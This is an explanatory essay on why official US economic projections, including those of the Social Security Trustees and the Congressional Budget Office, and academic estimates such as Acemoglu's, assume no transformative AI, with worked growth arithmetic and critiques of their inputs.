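# Why expert forecasts and economic analyses assume no transformative AI

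## What it means for a forecast to assume no transformative AI

Budget offices, pension actuaries and international bodies publish projections of how large an economy will be in ten, thirty or seventy-five years. Legislators use them to judge whether the state can afford a tax cut or a benefit, and pension schemes use them to set contributions. Nearly all of these projections show output growing at about the rate of recent decades. They rest on the continuity assumption, the stated or unstated premise that the future economy will behave like the recent past.

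Progress in artificial intelligence has put that premise in dispute. Published estimates of how much AI will add to annual economic growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Governments have to write budgets and make pension promises before the dispute is settled, so they plan around one part of that range, knowingly or not.

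### Transformative AI and its scale

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did, for instance by raising growth several-fold. An early definition, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, required a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky added, as a more concrete test, that AI would quite likely qualify if it could do, unaided and at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that earn more than half of the world's wages. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, complained that most readers still pictured something much smaller, like the "fourth industrial revolution" of popular discussion. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment, which changed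 far more after the industrial revolution than they did because of the Black Death or the two world wars.

Writers use the word "transformative" inconsistently. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, cite a report by the consultancy Accenture in which a "transformative effect on growth" meant a doubling of growth rates in developed countries. That would be a smaller change than the industrial revolution, which, as Trammell and Korinek describe it, took world growth from near zero to something over 2% a year.

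| Annual growth | Where it occurs | Time to double | Size after 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Rich countries in recent decades | 35 years | 1.6 times |
| 10% | The fastest catch-up economies, such as China after 1980 | 7 years | almost 10 times |
| 30% | No large economy for any sustained period | under 3 years | about 540 times |

Catch-up economies can copy machines and methods that richer countries have already developed, but no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth, as some economists quoted in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* pointed out. The literature calls growth above 30% a year explosive. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds 130% of its highest previous level, so recovery from a crash doesn't count. An ordinary boom is far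 smaller. EIG's *Understanding AI and Productivity* treats a lasting rise in annual productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.2% as substantial though hardly unprecedented. After a decade, that rise would leave GDP per person 7% higher than it would otherwise have been.

Many studies of AI and growth work with total factor productivity (TFP), which RAND describes as the residual: the growth that remains after one accounts for increases in labour hours and capital. If capital earns a third of national income, the sum is

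TFP growth = output growth − ⅓ × capital growth − ⅔ × growth in hours worked.

With output growing at 2%, capital at 2.4% and hours at 0.6%, TFP growth is 0.8%. A forecaster can take hours from population projections and tie capital to saving, so any view about technology usually enters the forecast through the TFP figure. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines AI as transformative if it raises TFP growth to at least three to five times its historical average, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). The IT boom of the late 1990s added about 0.6 percentage points to TFP growth, which is well below that threshold.

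Output growth seems a safer yardstick than TFP growth. If firms can build digital workers the way they build machines, statisticians may count those workers as capital, and output could then grow very fast with little growth in TFP. Erdil and Besiroglu model such a case, with technology held constant. Savings are split between ordinary capital and AI systems that each cost about $15,000 and do an average worker's job. Once the economy saves more than about a fifth of its output, growth exceeds 30% a year.

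Very capable AI need not be transformative in this economic sense. A forecaster can therefore assume no transformative AI either because they doubt that very capable AI will arrive or because they doubt that it would raise growth enough. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the spread of growth estimates largely to AI researchers anticipating artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across intellectual work, while most economists do not. But *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), the full paper behind the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, reports a survey in which most of the expert disagreement about long-run outcomes concerned what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less concerned how fast it would arrive.

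### Baselines and conditional forecasts

A baseline is the central projection against which analysts compare policies and alternative scenarios. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) prepares one for the US Congress, assuming that current laws on taxes and spending generally stay in place. The baseline is conditional on those laws, so when it misses because Congress changes them, the miss is not a forecasting error. The baseline has no similar condition on technology. CBO (2026) aims for projections "in the middle of the range of likely outcomes" under current law, and an AI boom could happen under current law.

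More generally, a conditional forecast describes what happens if a stated event occurs, while an unconditional forecast weighs all the possibilities. Karger and colleagues asked for both. Their respondents gave an all-things-considered forecast of growth, then separate forecasts for worlds of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, along with a probability for each world. For a consistent forecaster the two kinds fit together:

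expected growth = the sum, over all the worlds, of (probability of that world × expected growth in it).

Readers can easily mistake an analysis of what follows from an assumption for a prediction. For a 2025 conference, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek asked economists to suspend disbelief, assume that AI on a par with the brightest human minds exists, and work out what follows (*Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*). One contributor, Restrepo, derived a long-run economy in which labour's share of income approaches zero, but this result is conditional on that assumption and doesn't predict that the share will fall that far.

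### Four ways of assuming continuity

A forecaster can state that a projection ignores the chance that AI multiplies growth. Readers then know what is missing, but not how likely the forecaster thinks it is. Trammell and Korinek describe a similar but milder practice, noting that most earlier economic studies of AI considered only its "most immediate, moderate, and likely impacts".

A projection may also never mention AI. Readers then can't tell from the published tables whether the forecaster considered AI carefully and dismissed it or never thought about it.

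A forecast can also assume no transformative AI by extrapolating a past average. Wynne and Derr report in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, that US income per person has grown about 1.9% a year since 1870, through two world wars, the Great Depression, electrification and the computer. That average already includes several technological revolutions, but it does not include the earlier escape from near-zero growth. As Trammell and Korinek observe, a forecaster who takes a base rate from such a reference class (the past cases thought to resemble the present one) has ruled out in advance that AI could resemble the industrial revolution more than it resembles broadband.

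The assumption is easiest to miss when a forecast counts only what today's AI can do, because AI is the subject of the study. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate by Aghion and Bunel that rests on the tasks that GPT-4, a model released in 2023, could perform with the help of additional software. The estimate is a sound conditional forecast of how much productivity will rise if AI stays about that capable. It becomes a continuity assumption when someone quotes it as the effect AI will have. A projection that includes AI may therefore still assume no transformative AI. In *The Budget and Economic Outlook*, CBO director Swagel (2026) told a Senate subcommittee that the agency's projection of 1.8% average growth for 2027 to 2036 already includes gains from wider use of generative AI.

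Considering transformative AI and judging it unlikely is different from any of these, even when it leads to the same number. Wynne and Derr do so explicitly, charting income per person to 2050 along the old trend, along a path where machines abolish scarcity and along one where they end the human species. They write that little empirical evidence would lead them to put much weight on either extreme, and they prefer a scenario in which AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade. This may seem too quick, since they give no figure and "much weight" might mean 1% or 10%, but it is a judgement that evidence could overturn. The difference would show if forecasters learned that transformative AI was twice as likely as they had thought. Wynne and Derr would have a judgement to revise, while a forecaster who had only extended a trend line would have no way to include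 the new information in the calculation.

### How a median hides a tail

Suppose a forecaster sees an 86% chance that the economy grows at 2% a year and a 14% chance that it grows at 10%. These numbers are illustrative. The 14% matches the average chance that economists in the Forecasting Research Institute survey gave to rapid AI progress by 2030, but the median economist expected growth far below 10% even in that case.

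The median growth rate is 2%, since more than half of the probability sits there. The mean is 0.86 × 2 + 0.14 × 10, or 3.1%. Over 24 years the gap widens. At 2% the economy reaches 1.61 times its present size and at 10% it reaches 9.85 times, so the median economy is 1.6 times today's, while the probability-weighted average is

0.86 × 1.61 + 0.14 × 9.85 ≈ 2.8 times.

Half of that average comes from the unlikely future. (Compounding the mean growth rate of 3.1% for 24 years gives only 2.1 times. Averaging the growth rates first loses much of what compounding does in the fast case.)

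The median can also stay the same when a forecaster's views change substantially. If the chance of fast growth rises from 14% to 49%, the median is still 2%. A forecaster who thinks transformative AI is impossible could therefore publish the same central projection as one who gives it almost a 50% chance.

A range around the central figure does little to show how much probability a forecast leaves for transformative growth. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives a roughly two-thirds chance that growth in nominal GDP (output before adjustment for inflation), averaged from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036, lies between 2.7% and 5.1% a year. If the remaining third splits evenly, about 17% of the probability lies above the range, so a 14% chance of transformative growth would be consistent with the published figures.

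Forecasters should not necessarily publish the mean. In the example, the mean is an economy 2.8 times today's size, which occurs in neither future. The median may be enough for a legislature estimating the cost of a road bill, but a pension scheme that wants to know how wrong its plans could be needs to see both futures and their odds.

### Rival explanations

Perhaps forecasters assume continuity because steady growth is the best-supported forecast. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave reasons such as historical base rates, slow adoption, ageing populations and infrastructure shortages. If this explanation is correct, forecasters who aren't bound by official rules and investors with money at stake should reach similar figures. Most past predictions of a break in growth should also have proved wrong, and forecasts should change when good evidence of a break appears. The explanation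 accounts for a median forecast of 2% growth better than it accounts for the omission of less likely outcomes, because strong evidence for the median doesn't justify leaving those outcomes out.

A second explanation is that rules and mandates constrain official forecasts. If this is right, official figures should differ from what the same staff would say in private, official documents should cite the rule, and forecasts made without a mandate should vary more widely. CBO supports this explanation less than it seems to. Most of its baseline rules are set in law, and an older CBO paper, *What Is a Current-Law Economic Baseline?*, notes that the agency must produce a kind of forecast that others need not. But the requirement described there concerns fiscal policy and does not fix the growth of technology. A defender of this explanation would have to point to a less formal constraint, such as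 a legislature's need for one stable benchmark.

Forecasts may assume no transformative AI because of the models used to make them. Some growth models take constant technical progress as an input and, as Trammell and Korinek note, leave it unexplained. A forecaster using such a model can include a strong view about AI only by changing that input by hand. If model design is the cause, a forecaster who switches models but keeps the same beliefs about AI should get a very different answer. Erdil and Besiroglu's review suggests that this can happen, since growth models often yield explosive growth by default once AI can replace people in most tasks. Model design would still not explain why forecasters picked the models they did.

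Incentives might explain why forecasters assume no transformative AI. A forecaster who is alone in wrongly predicting 10% growth may not be asked again, whereas one who wrongly predicts 2% along with everyone else shares the mistake. If incentives are the explanation, signed forecasts should cluster more tightly than anonymous ones, and forecasters should revise towards each other. Views should also vary with who pays the forecaster. This could raise forecasts as well as lower them, since people at AI companies can gain from high expectations.

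The cause may instead be cognitive bias. Anchoring is the pull of a starting number on a later estimate, and 2% is an easy number to start from. Salience is how strongly something draws attention, whatever its importance, and a growth path no one has lived through may draw little. Normalcy bias is the tendency to interpret warnings as compatible with life going on as usual. If these biases affect forecasts, an irrelevant number or a change of wording should shift them, and forecasters with no mandate and no reputation at risk should still stay close to the trend. But forecasters relying on sound evidence should stay close to the trend too, so it is hard to tell the two explanations apart from survey answers alone. Researchers would also need to see whether the answers change with the evidence or with the wording, and in which direction the forecasts err once the outcomes are known.

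All five can hold at once. For example, a forecasting office may have a mandate to publish a single central number, a model that takes productivity growth from a historical average, and a chief economist who sincerely thinks that average is the best guide. Without the mandate, the office would probably still publish the same number. A forecast made for a bad reason can also be correct, as when someone expects 2% growth only out of habit and growth turns out to be 2%.

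## What official long-range projections assume about AI

The United States is a useful case for studying how official forecasters treat AI because several public bodies forecast the same economy and publish their reasons. The Social Security Trustees, who report annually to Congress on the public pension system's finances, look 75 years ahead. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) looks ten years ahead in its main outlook and thirty in a longer one, and the White House publishes its own forecast. Their annual growth forecasts differ by more than a percentage point, but none of the central forecasts comes close to the growth that transformative AI would imply.

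### How the Trustees arrive at 1.63%

The Trustees' projections depend heavily on productivity, or output per hour worked. Productivity drives wages, which determine both what workers pay into the system and what they later draw from it. According to RAND, growth in output per hour comes from a better-qualified workforce, more capital per worker, and growth in total factor productivity (TFP). The Trustees forecast the total without projecting these parts separately. The Social Security Administration's actuaries give the derivation in a memorandum, *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026).

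The actuaries begin with businesses outside farming, which produce about three-quarters of GDP. They assume that output per hour in these businesses will grow 2.00% a year. Their starting point is the average growth over the six complete business cycles from 1969 to 2019, which was 1.88% a year. Growth was only 1.49% a year in the last of those cycles, but it was 2.03% from 1959 to 2024, the longest period for which they trust the data.

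The whole economy comes out lower. Farms, at 1% of GDP, get the same 2.00%. Households account for another 7%, nearly all of it the rent that homeowners would be paying if they didn't own their homes, and the actuaries let this part grow at the same rate as the whole economy. Nonprofit institutions and government make up the remaining 17%, with productivity growth of zero. Writing g for growth in the whole economy's output per hour:

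g = (0.75 + 0.01) × 2.00% + 0.07 × g + 0.17 × 0%

This gives g = 1.52% ÷ 0.93, or 1.63%.

The zero for charity hospitals and tax offices follows from an accounting rule rather than from pessimism about AI. Statisticians measure what public employees produce by the hours they work, valued at the pay of a base year. If AI let a tax office do the same work in half the hours, the measured output of its staff would also halve, and their measured productivity would not change. The zero would therefore be about right even if AI transformed public administration.

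Output per hour in the whole economy actually grew 1.78% a year over the same 65 years. Some of that growth came from people leaving farms for more productive work. This can't happen again on the same scale, because farming's share of hours worked has fallen from 3.7% in 1974 to 1.4%. The actuaries hold the sector weights fixed to avoid counting on such shifts.

The Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) assumes that productivity growth averages 1.61% a year until 2031 and stays at 1.63% from 2032 to 2100. The Trustees expect the labour force to grow by only 0.1% a year after 2035, so total output grows only slightly faster than output per hour.

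The choice of years matters much less than the decision to forecast from postwar averages, because no cycle in the table yields transformative growth. Business productivity grew 1.23% a year in the slowest of the six cycles, from 1973 to 1979, and 2.97% in the fastest, from 1969 to 1973. The same formula converts these rates to 1.0% and 2.4% for the whole economy.

### How narrow the range is

The Trustees also publish an optimistic and a pessimistic case, which they call "low-cost" and "high-cost" because of what each would mean for the pension system. Productivity grows 1.93% a year in the optimistic case and 1.33% in the pessimistic one. Over the 65 years from 2035 to 2100, output per hour multiplies by

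- 1.0193⁶⁵ ≈ 3.5 in the optimistic case,
- 1.0163⁶⁵ ≈ 2.9 in the intermediate case,
- 1.0133⁶⁵ ≈ 2.4 in the pessimistic case.

After 65 years, output per hour of work is less than 50% higher in the optimistic scenario than in the pessimistic one.

There is a reasonable argument for a range this narrow, because fast and slow periods of productivity growth partly cancel out over 65 years. The Social Security Administration reports that output per hour grew 2.78% a year from 1948 to 1973, 1.28% from 1973 to 1995, 2.48% from 1995 to 2005 and 1.36% from 2005 to 2024. If the rest of the century consists of similar periods, an average much above 1.93% would be surprising.

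The range is too narrow if the rest of the century could include a period unlike these. If output per hour grew 5% a year for six years and then returned to 1.63% for the other 59, it would finish slightly above the optimistic case. Growth of 5% is about three times the Trustees' assumption but near the low end of what anyone would call transformative, and six years is short for an industrial revolution.

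Another assumption, labour's share of GDP, may matter more for pensions because payroll taxes fall on earnings. The Social Security Administration puts that share at 58.0% in 2025, and the Trustees expect it to recover to 61.2% by 2035 and stay near that level. In the pessimistic case it still recovers to 60.5%. None of the three cases combines fast output growth with a falling labour share, which many economists would expect if machines took over a large part of the work. By 2100, output per hour is about 21% higher in the optimistic case than in the intermediate one. A fall in labour's share from 61% to about 51% would cancel the effect of that gain on earnings.

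### AI as a reason to keep the number

The Trustees Report's discussion of productivity doesn't mention AI. The actuaries discuss it in their memorandum, where they describe a dispute among economists. Robert Gordon argues that no invention as powerful as electricity or the internal combustion engine has appeared since the 1970s, and that another is unlikely soon. Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors think AI is such an invention. They expect growth to be slow at first, while firms invest in the technology and reorganise around it.

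The actuaries partly agree with Brynjolfsson. They see an "emerging consensus" that AI is a general-purpose technology, one that spreads across the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. They quote the US National Academies as reporting that AI could raise productivity growth "substantially" in the coming decade. But they find no agreement on how large the effect will be or how long it will last. They conclude that if AI does boost productivity for a time, it will help lift productivity growth from its recent slow rate to the long-run average that the Trustees already assume.

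The forecast therefore uses AI as a reason to keep assumed productivity growth at 1.63% a year. The argument is coherent, because output per hour in the whole economy grew 1.20% a year from 2007 to 2019, and growth had to rise by 0.43 percentage points for the Trustees to be right. AI could plausibly supply that increase, but the argument holds only if AI's effect is roughly that size. If AI adds three points a year, the argument gives no reason to stay at 1.63%.

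It also depends on recent growth being slow, which is no longer obvious. The same memorandum puts growth from 2019 to 2024 at 1.90% a year, already above the assumed rate. If AI caused little of that growth, its effect is still to come and would be added to the 1.90%. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by Federal Reserve staff, gives this some support. It finds only small effects of AI on aggregate productivity so far and attributes the recent pickup mostly to causes that predate generative AI.

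But the pickup may not last. Luck, in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, cites a measure of TFP from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that excludes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. It rose just 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while output per hour rose about 2.5%. If that measure is the better guide, the underlying trend is still weak and the actuaries' argument holds. A few more years of data should help to settle this, but they would show only whether AI's early effects fit under the assumed average.

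The actuaries cite no rule that obliges them to use history. They write that the pace and effects of innovation are "extremely difficult to foresee" and that long historical trends remain the best basis. There is no reason to doubt that they consider this the best-supported forecast. But one test of that explanation was whether forecasts change when good evidence arrives, and a 65-year average changes very little. If business productivity grew 5% a year for a decade, the average would rise only from about 2.0% to about 2.5%. The Trustees' assumption for productivity growth in the whole economy was 1.68% in 2015 and 1.63% in 2019, and it is 1.63% now.

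### CBO's tenth of a point

CBO assumes AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth from 2026 to 2036, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*. By 2036, this would make output about 1% higher than it would have been without AI, as Bove (2026) reported from the same CBO outlook in *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*.

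The figure feeds into a Solow-type growth model, which combines labour, capital and TFP to project how much the economy can produce. CBO (2025) lists potential TFP in nonfarm business among the model's main inputs. The effect of AI is easy to overlook among the other inputs. In its January update, CBO (2026) names generative AI and the 2025 tax law as supports for growth in 2027 and 2028, but lower immigration and the law's fading boost to demand partly offset them, and it projects growth of 1.8% a year. In the February outlook, CBO (2026) describes growth after 2026 as generally the same as it had projected in January 2025.

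CBO also doesn't expect AI to speed up growth towards the end of the decade. It projects that the economy's sustainable output will grow 2.1% a year until 2030 and 1.8% a year from 2031 to 2036, because output per worker will grow more slowly in the later period, when AI should be in wider use.

CBO wrote about AI very differently in December 2024. The House Budget Committee (2024), which had commissioned the report, quoted its statement that AI "could transform society" in the way that the steam engine and electrification had. Steam is the standard example of the change that defines transformative AI. The two documents don't contradict each other, because "could" is compatible with a 1% chance or a 50% chance, and the analysis was qualitative. The abstract of CBO (2024) described the direction, size and timing of AI's effects on the budget as uncertain, and the report contained no number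 for the forecasters to carry over. They needed a central figure even if they were wholly uncertain about the direction of the effect, so a small positive one is unsurprising.

CBO's convention of aiming for the middle of the likely outcomes would keep the figure small even if the agency took transformation seriously. Take its two-thirds range for nominal GDP growth to 2036 and assume that the probabilities follow a bell curve. Adding a 6% chance of growth far above the range moves the middle up by about 0.1 points. Adding a 14% chance moves it by about a quarter of a point. (With only two possible growth rates, as in the earlier example, it would not move at all.)

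An AI effect of 0.1 points could reflect either a small chance of transformative AI or a small, dependable gain. CBO attributes its figure to wider adoption of generative AI, which suggests the dependable gain.

Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office who has since worked on AI budget scenarios with Dynan and Sheiner, told Columbia Gorge News that he would "put in a bigger boost" than the office's 0.1 points if he were writing the forecast, though he didn't think anybody could know the real figure. His view fits the idea that mandates hold official forecasts down, but he is only one person, and he may disagree with his former employer for reasons unrelated to its mandate.

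CBO is now revising its view. *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone* (Ma, 2026) reports that Swagel told a conference in October 2026 that the agency had detected a rise in TFP growth, that its forecasts due in early 2027 would incorporate its views on AI, and that future growth would be stronger, though he gave no figure. This is some evidence that CBO's projection responds to data in a way that the Trustees' can't. However, a rise in measured productivity prompted the revision, and an agency that waits for such a rise will always learn of a break in growth after it has begun.

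### Central forecasts compared

The actuaries collected other bodies' projections while preparing their own. These are the ones for output per hour in the whole economy, with the Trustees' three cases among them:

| Forecast | Annual growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| CBO, March 2025 | 1.32% | 2035–2055 |
| Trustees, pessimistic case | 1.33% | 2035–2100 |
| Trustees, intermediate case | 1.63% | 2032–2100 |
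| Trustees, optimistic case | 1.93% | 2030–2100 |
| Office of Management and Budget (OMB), 2025 | 2.41% | 2035 only |

CBO's central forecast nearly matches the Trustees' pessimistic case. The central forecast of OMB, which prepares the president's budget, is well above their optimistic case, although it covers only a single year. So the best guesses of two official bodies fall at or beyond the edges of the range that a third publishes as reasonable, even though none of the three assumes transformative AI. Private forecasts are close to the Trustees'. For business productivity growth, the Trustees assume 2.00%, while S&P Global projects 2.04% over twenty years and Moody's Analytics 2.13%. Neither firm has a mandate from Congress, so official rules can't fully explain why long-range forecasts are near 2%.

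The White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026) projects real GDP growth of 3.0% a year over the eleven-year budget window, compared with CBO's 1.8%. *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, infers that higher productivity from AI is a significant part of the administration's reasoning.

CBO quantifies AI's effect, the Trustees' actuaries discuss AI without giving a figure, and the administration appears to count on it for part of a higher growth rate. Even 3.0% is less than double CBO's rate. The administration expects a very good decade by recent standards, while its critics expect an ordinary one.

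### Why a budget office might keep AI small

A baseline serves mainly as a point of comparison. When CBO estimates what a bill would cost, it compares the budget with and without the bill, and an error in the growth forecast affects both budgets. Suppose a tax cut costs 1% of GDP. After ten years at 3.0% growth, the economy would be about 12% larger than after ten years at 1.8%. The tax cut would therefore cost about 12% more in dollars, but still 1% of GDP and still twice as much as a tax cut half its size. For ranking proposals, it matters most that everyone uses the same forecast and that nobody promoting a proposal chooses it.

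High growth forecasts also help whoever is in power. The Washington Examiner article describes how faster growth, higher tariffs and lower interest rates let the administration project that the deficit will halve over ten years rather than double. Lawder and Cowan reported that CBO's small figure of 0.1 points undercut the administration's case for lower interest rates, which relied on AI productivity gains. If CBO had used a full point, it would have endorsed one side's main premise in an ongoing dispute on the basis of a guess. A budget office that guessed at breakthroughs could also be accused of using them to hide deficits, and it would have no record of past cases to cite in its defense.

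Riedl (2026), in *Even an AI-sparked economic miracle will not save the federal budget*, argues that Congress can't just hope for AI to fix the deficit. Planning for a boom that fails to arrive is a worse mistake than planning for ordinary growth and getting a boom, because the first leaves Congress with the debt and the second leaves it with money to spare.

This seems right for a modest boom. It's less clear for a transformative one, because extra growth leaves money to spare only if it reaches the tax base, and the US pension system taxes wages. Bove (2026), in *AI could wipe $2.2 trillion off the national debt*, lists other ways AI could offset its benefits to the budget, including longer lives, a shrinking labour force and an AI arms race. Planning for 1.8% growth is cautious if the danger is weak growth, but it doesn't prepare the budget for output tripling while payrolls shrink.

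### What goes wrong when readers take the baseline for a forecast

The arguments for using a conventional baseline don't require readers to believe it. A legislator can use 1.8% growth to compare two tax bills while thinking that actual growth might well be different. In practice, it is easy to confuse using a baseline with believing it. *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*, from the Washington think tank Third Way, concludes that experts agree AI will probably improve productivity and "modestly strengthen economic growth", and that it is unlikely to meaningfully alter the path of the national debt. This accurately describes official central forecasts but not what experts think could happen, because some published estimates are far higher.

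The alternative scenarios that official bodies publish differ little from their baselines. CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2026) works through four economic scenarios, all chosen because they would increase the deficit. Each adds between $166 billion and $379 billion to a projected ten-year total of $24.4 trillion, or roughly 0.7% to 1.6%. The scenarios are useful for showing how sensitive the budget is to slightly worse economic conditions, but a reader who takes them as the full range of plausible futures will wrongly conclude that the economy can barely change the deficit.

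Swagel's remarks in October show how the convention can turn into a claim about the world. Asked how fast the economy would have to grow to stop the debt from rising relative to GDP, he estimated 5% to 6% a year after inflation, according to Ma. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had put the figure at 3%, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model's estimate is 3.5% to 4%. Swagel thought it "probably not plausible" that growth alone would stabilise the debt, partly because faster growth also tends to raise interest rates and Social Security benefits. That is hard to dispute as a central forecast. But growth of 5% to 6%, about three times CBO's projection, is the threshold for transformative AI, so if his remark is taken to cover all possible futures, it rules out transformative AI without an argument.

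CBO's assumption about AI matters more for its later projections. AEI reports that CBO projects the main Social Security trust fund will run out of reserves in 2032. Even if AI added ten times what CBO assumes, output would be only about 6% higher by then, and Congress would face much the same decision. For 2047 to 2056, CBO projects that spending on Social Security and Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, will exceed the payroll taxes and premiums that fund them by an average of 5.2% of GDP. That projection assumes that growth stays near its historical rate for two more decades and that workers continue to receive about the same share of what the economy produces.

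## How studies of AI's economic impact arrive at small effects

CBO's figure of a tenth of a percentage point a year is close to what the best-known academic estimate implies. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel prize that year, estimated that AI would add roughly 1% to US GDP over ten years. Later studies have borrowed his method and often his numbers, so much of the literature depends on a handful of inputs, most of them from research on the AI systems of 2023 and 2024.

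### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu treats the economy as a set of tasks, such as summarising a document or answering a customer's complaint, that people or machines can perform. AI makes some tasks cheaper. To find the effect on the whole economy, he estimates what share of tasks AI will change and how much it will save on each.

He calculates that 20% of US labour tasks, weighted by wages, are exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do most of the work involved. Using AI would be profitable in 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. Labour costs in these tasks fall by 27%. Since wages are only part of what a task costs, the total cost of doing it falls by 14.4%. The rise in TFP over ten years is then

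exposed tasks × share worth automating × labour-cost saving × labour's share of costs

= 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.53 ≈ 0.66%.

That is less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

The labour share in this formula converts a saving on wages into a saving on the whole task. It doesn't measure how much of the economy AI can reach. A bank clerk also needs an office and a computer, and the calculation assumes that AI makes neither of them cheaper. Acemoglu applies labour shares industry by industry, and his results imply an average of about 53%. An earlier draft gave a TFP gain of 0.71%, the figure that AI Frontiers and many others quote. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025), a collection of forecasts by the economist Tom Cunningham, lists the same 20%, 23% and 27% for that draft, so the labour share seems to be what changed, and a share of 57% would give 0.71%.

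Acemoglu uses a version of Hulten's theorem to justify multiplying shares by savings, even though every price in an economy affects every other. Suppose that firms spend 1% of GDP on reviewing contracts and that a new tool makes the work 10% cheaper. The tool frees labour and equipment worth 0.1% of GDP, and productivity rises by that amount. It hardly matters where the freed workers go, because in a competitive economy an extra worker adds about the same value in one place as in another. An economist can therefore add up the savings without tracing how the economy adjusts. But the theorem is exact only for small changes. A very large saving alters prices and spending, so the original 1% no longer measures how much contract review matters.

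Higher productivity also encourages investment. Counting this investment, Acemoglu expects GDP to rise by 0.93% to 1.16%, or by up to 1.56% if firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier waves of automation.

Acemoglu thinks even the TFP figure may be too high, because researchers have mostly measured AI's benefits in tasks that are easy to learn. He expects AI to help less with harder tasks, such as those where the right decision depends on context and no objective score shows whether it was right. He classes at most 73% of the exposed work as easy and assumes the gain on the rest is a quarter as large. This multiplies the total by 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25, or about 0.80, and lowers it from 0.66% to 0.53%. He calls these assumptions speculative.

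### Where the inputs come from

The 20% comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to help rate how much of each task AI could do. Acemoglu notes that they allowed for some improvement over the chatbots of 2023, including better computer vision and software built on top of language models.

The ratings can be interpreted in different ways, however. They sort tasks into five categories, according to whether AI could do none of the work, up to 50%, 50–90%, 90–99% or all of it. Eloundou and colleagues also gave the categories scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, for ease of comparison. According to *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), a Penn Wharton Budget Model study, Acemoglu read those scores as percentages of the work. He therefore took the middle category to mean that AI could do exactly half of a task, and left it out because he was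 counting only tasks where AI could do more than half. Arnon includes that category at 70%, the midpoint of its range, and counts the next one at 95% instead of Acemoglu's 75%. With these changes, the same ratings give an exposure of 40% instead of 20%.

The 23% has a weaker connection to the AI systems in question. Svanberg and colleagues estimated it for computer vision, as the fraction of exposed tasks in which a vision system would cost less than it saved. Acemoglu applies it to AI in general. This was a reasonable stopgap in 2024, when nobody had a comparable figure for language models, but language models and vision systems probably have quite different costs. A firm that already pays for a language model to draft letters can immediately try it on contracts, whereas a camera system for inspecting bread may be of no use for inspecting anything else.

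The 27% is the average of two results. In Arnon's summary, customer-service agents with an AI assistant completed 14% more tasks, and people doing basic professional writing with ChatGPT-3.5 worked 40% faster. Both studies measured people working with AI, so they don't show what happens to costs when AI does a task alone.

### Reworking the sum

Since the formula only multiplies, it is easy to see how far more generous inputs would take it. These variants keep Acemoglu's 14.4% saving on the total cost of each task:

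| Tasks exposed | Share of those worth automating | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (Acemoglu) | 23% | 0.66% |
| 40% (Arnon's exposure) | 23% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 100% | 2.9% |
| 60% | 100% | 8.6% |

In the last row, AI reaches three times as much of the economy as Acemoglu assumed, and firms use it everywhere it could help. TFP still rises by less than 9% over a decade, or about 0.8 percentage points a year. If investment responded in the same proportion as in Acemoglu's main GDP estimate, GDP would rise by 12% to 15%. That would raise annual growth from about 2% to a little over 3%, which is strong but not transformative.

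The saving per task keeps the result low. The 27% measures how much AI helps a person, so it makes little sense to combine it with full automation. If AI instead did the exposed 60% of tasks by itself, at a tenth of what the workers cost, the labour-cost saving would be 90% and the formula would give 29%. Even this is too low, because the formula is accurate only for small savings. An economy that can make the same output with 29% fewer inputs can make about 40% more with the same inputs. TFP would then grow 3.4 percentage points a year faster for ten years, enough to take US growth from about 2% to more than 5%.

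The formula can only produce a one-off gain in productivity, whatever the inputs. Once firms have adopted AI wherever it is profitable, productivity stays higher but growth returns to its old rate. In Arnon's projection, for example, AI's contribution to annual TFP growth peaks at about 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then falls to less than 0.04.

The formula has no terms for AI that speeds up research and so makes later inventions arrive sooner, for new products, or for AI that keeps improving after the decade's savings have been counted. Acemoglu acknowledges several of these omissions. He leaves out revolutionary effects on science because such large advances "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame". The small result therefore depends partly on a forecast about AI.

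### How later studies reuse the numbers

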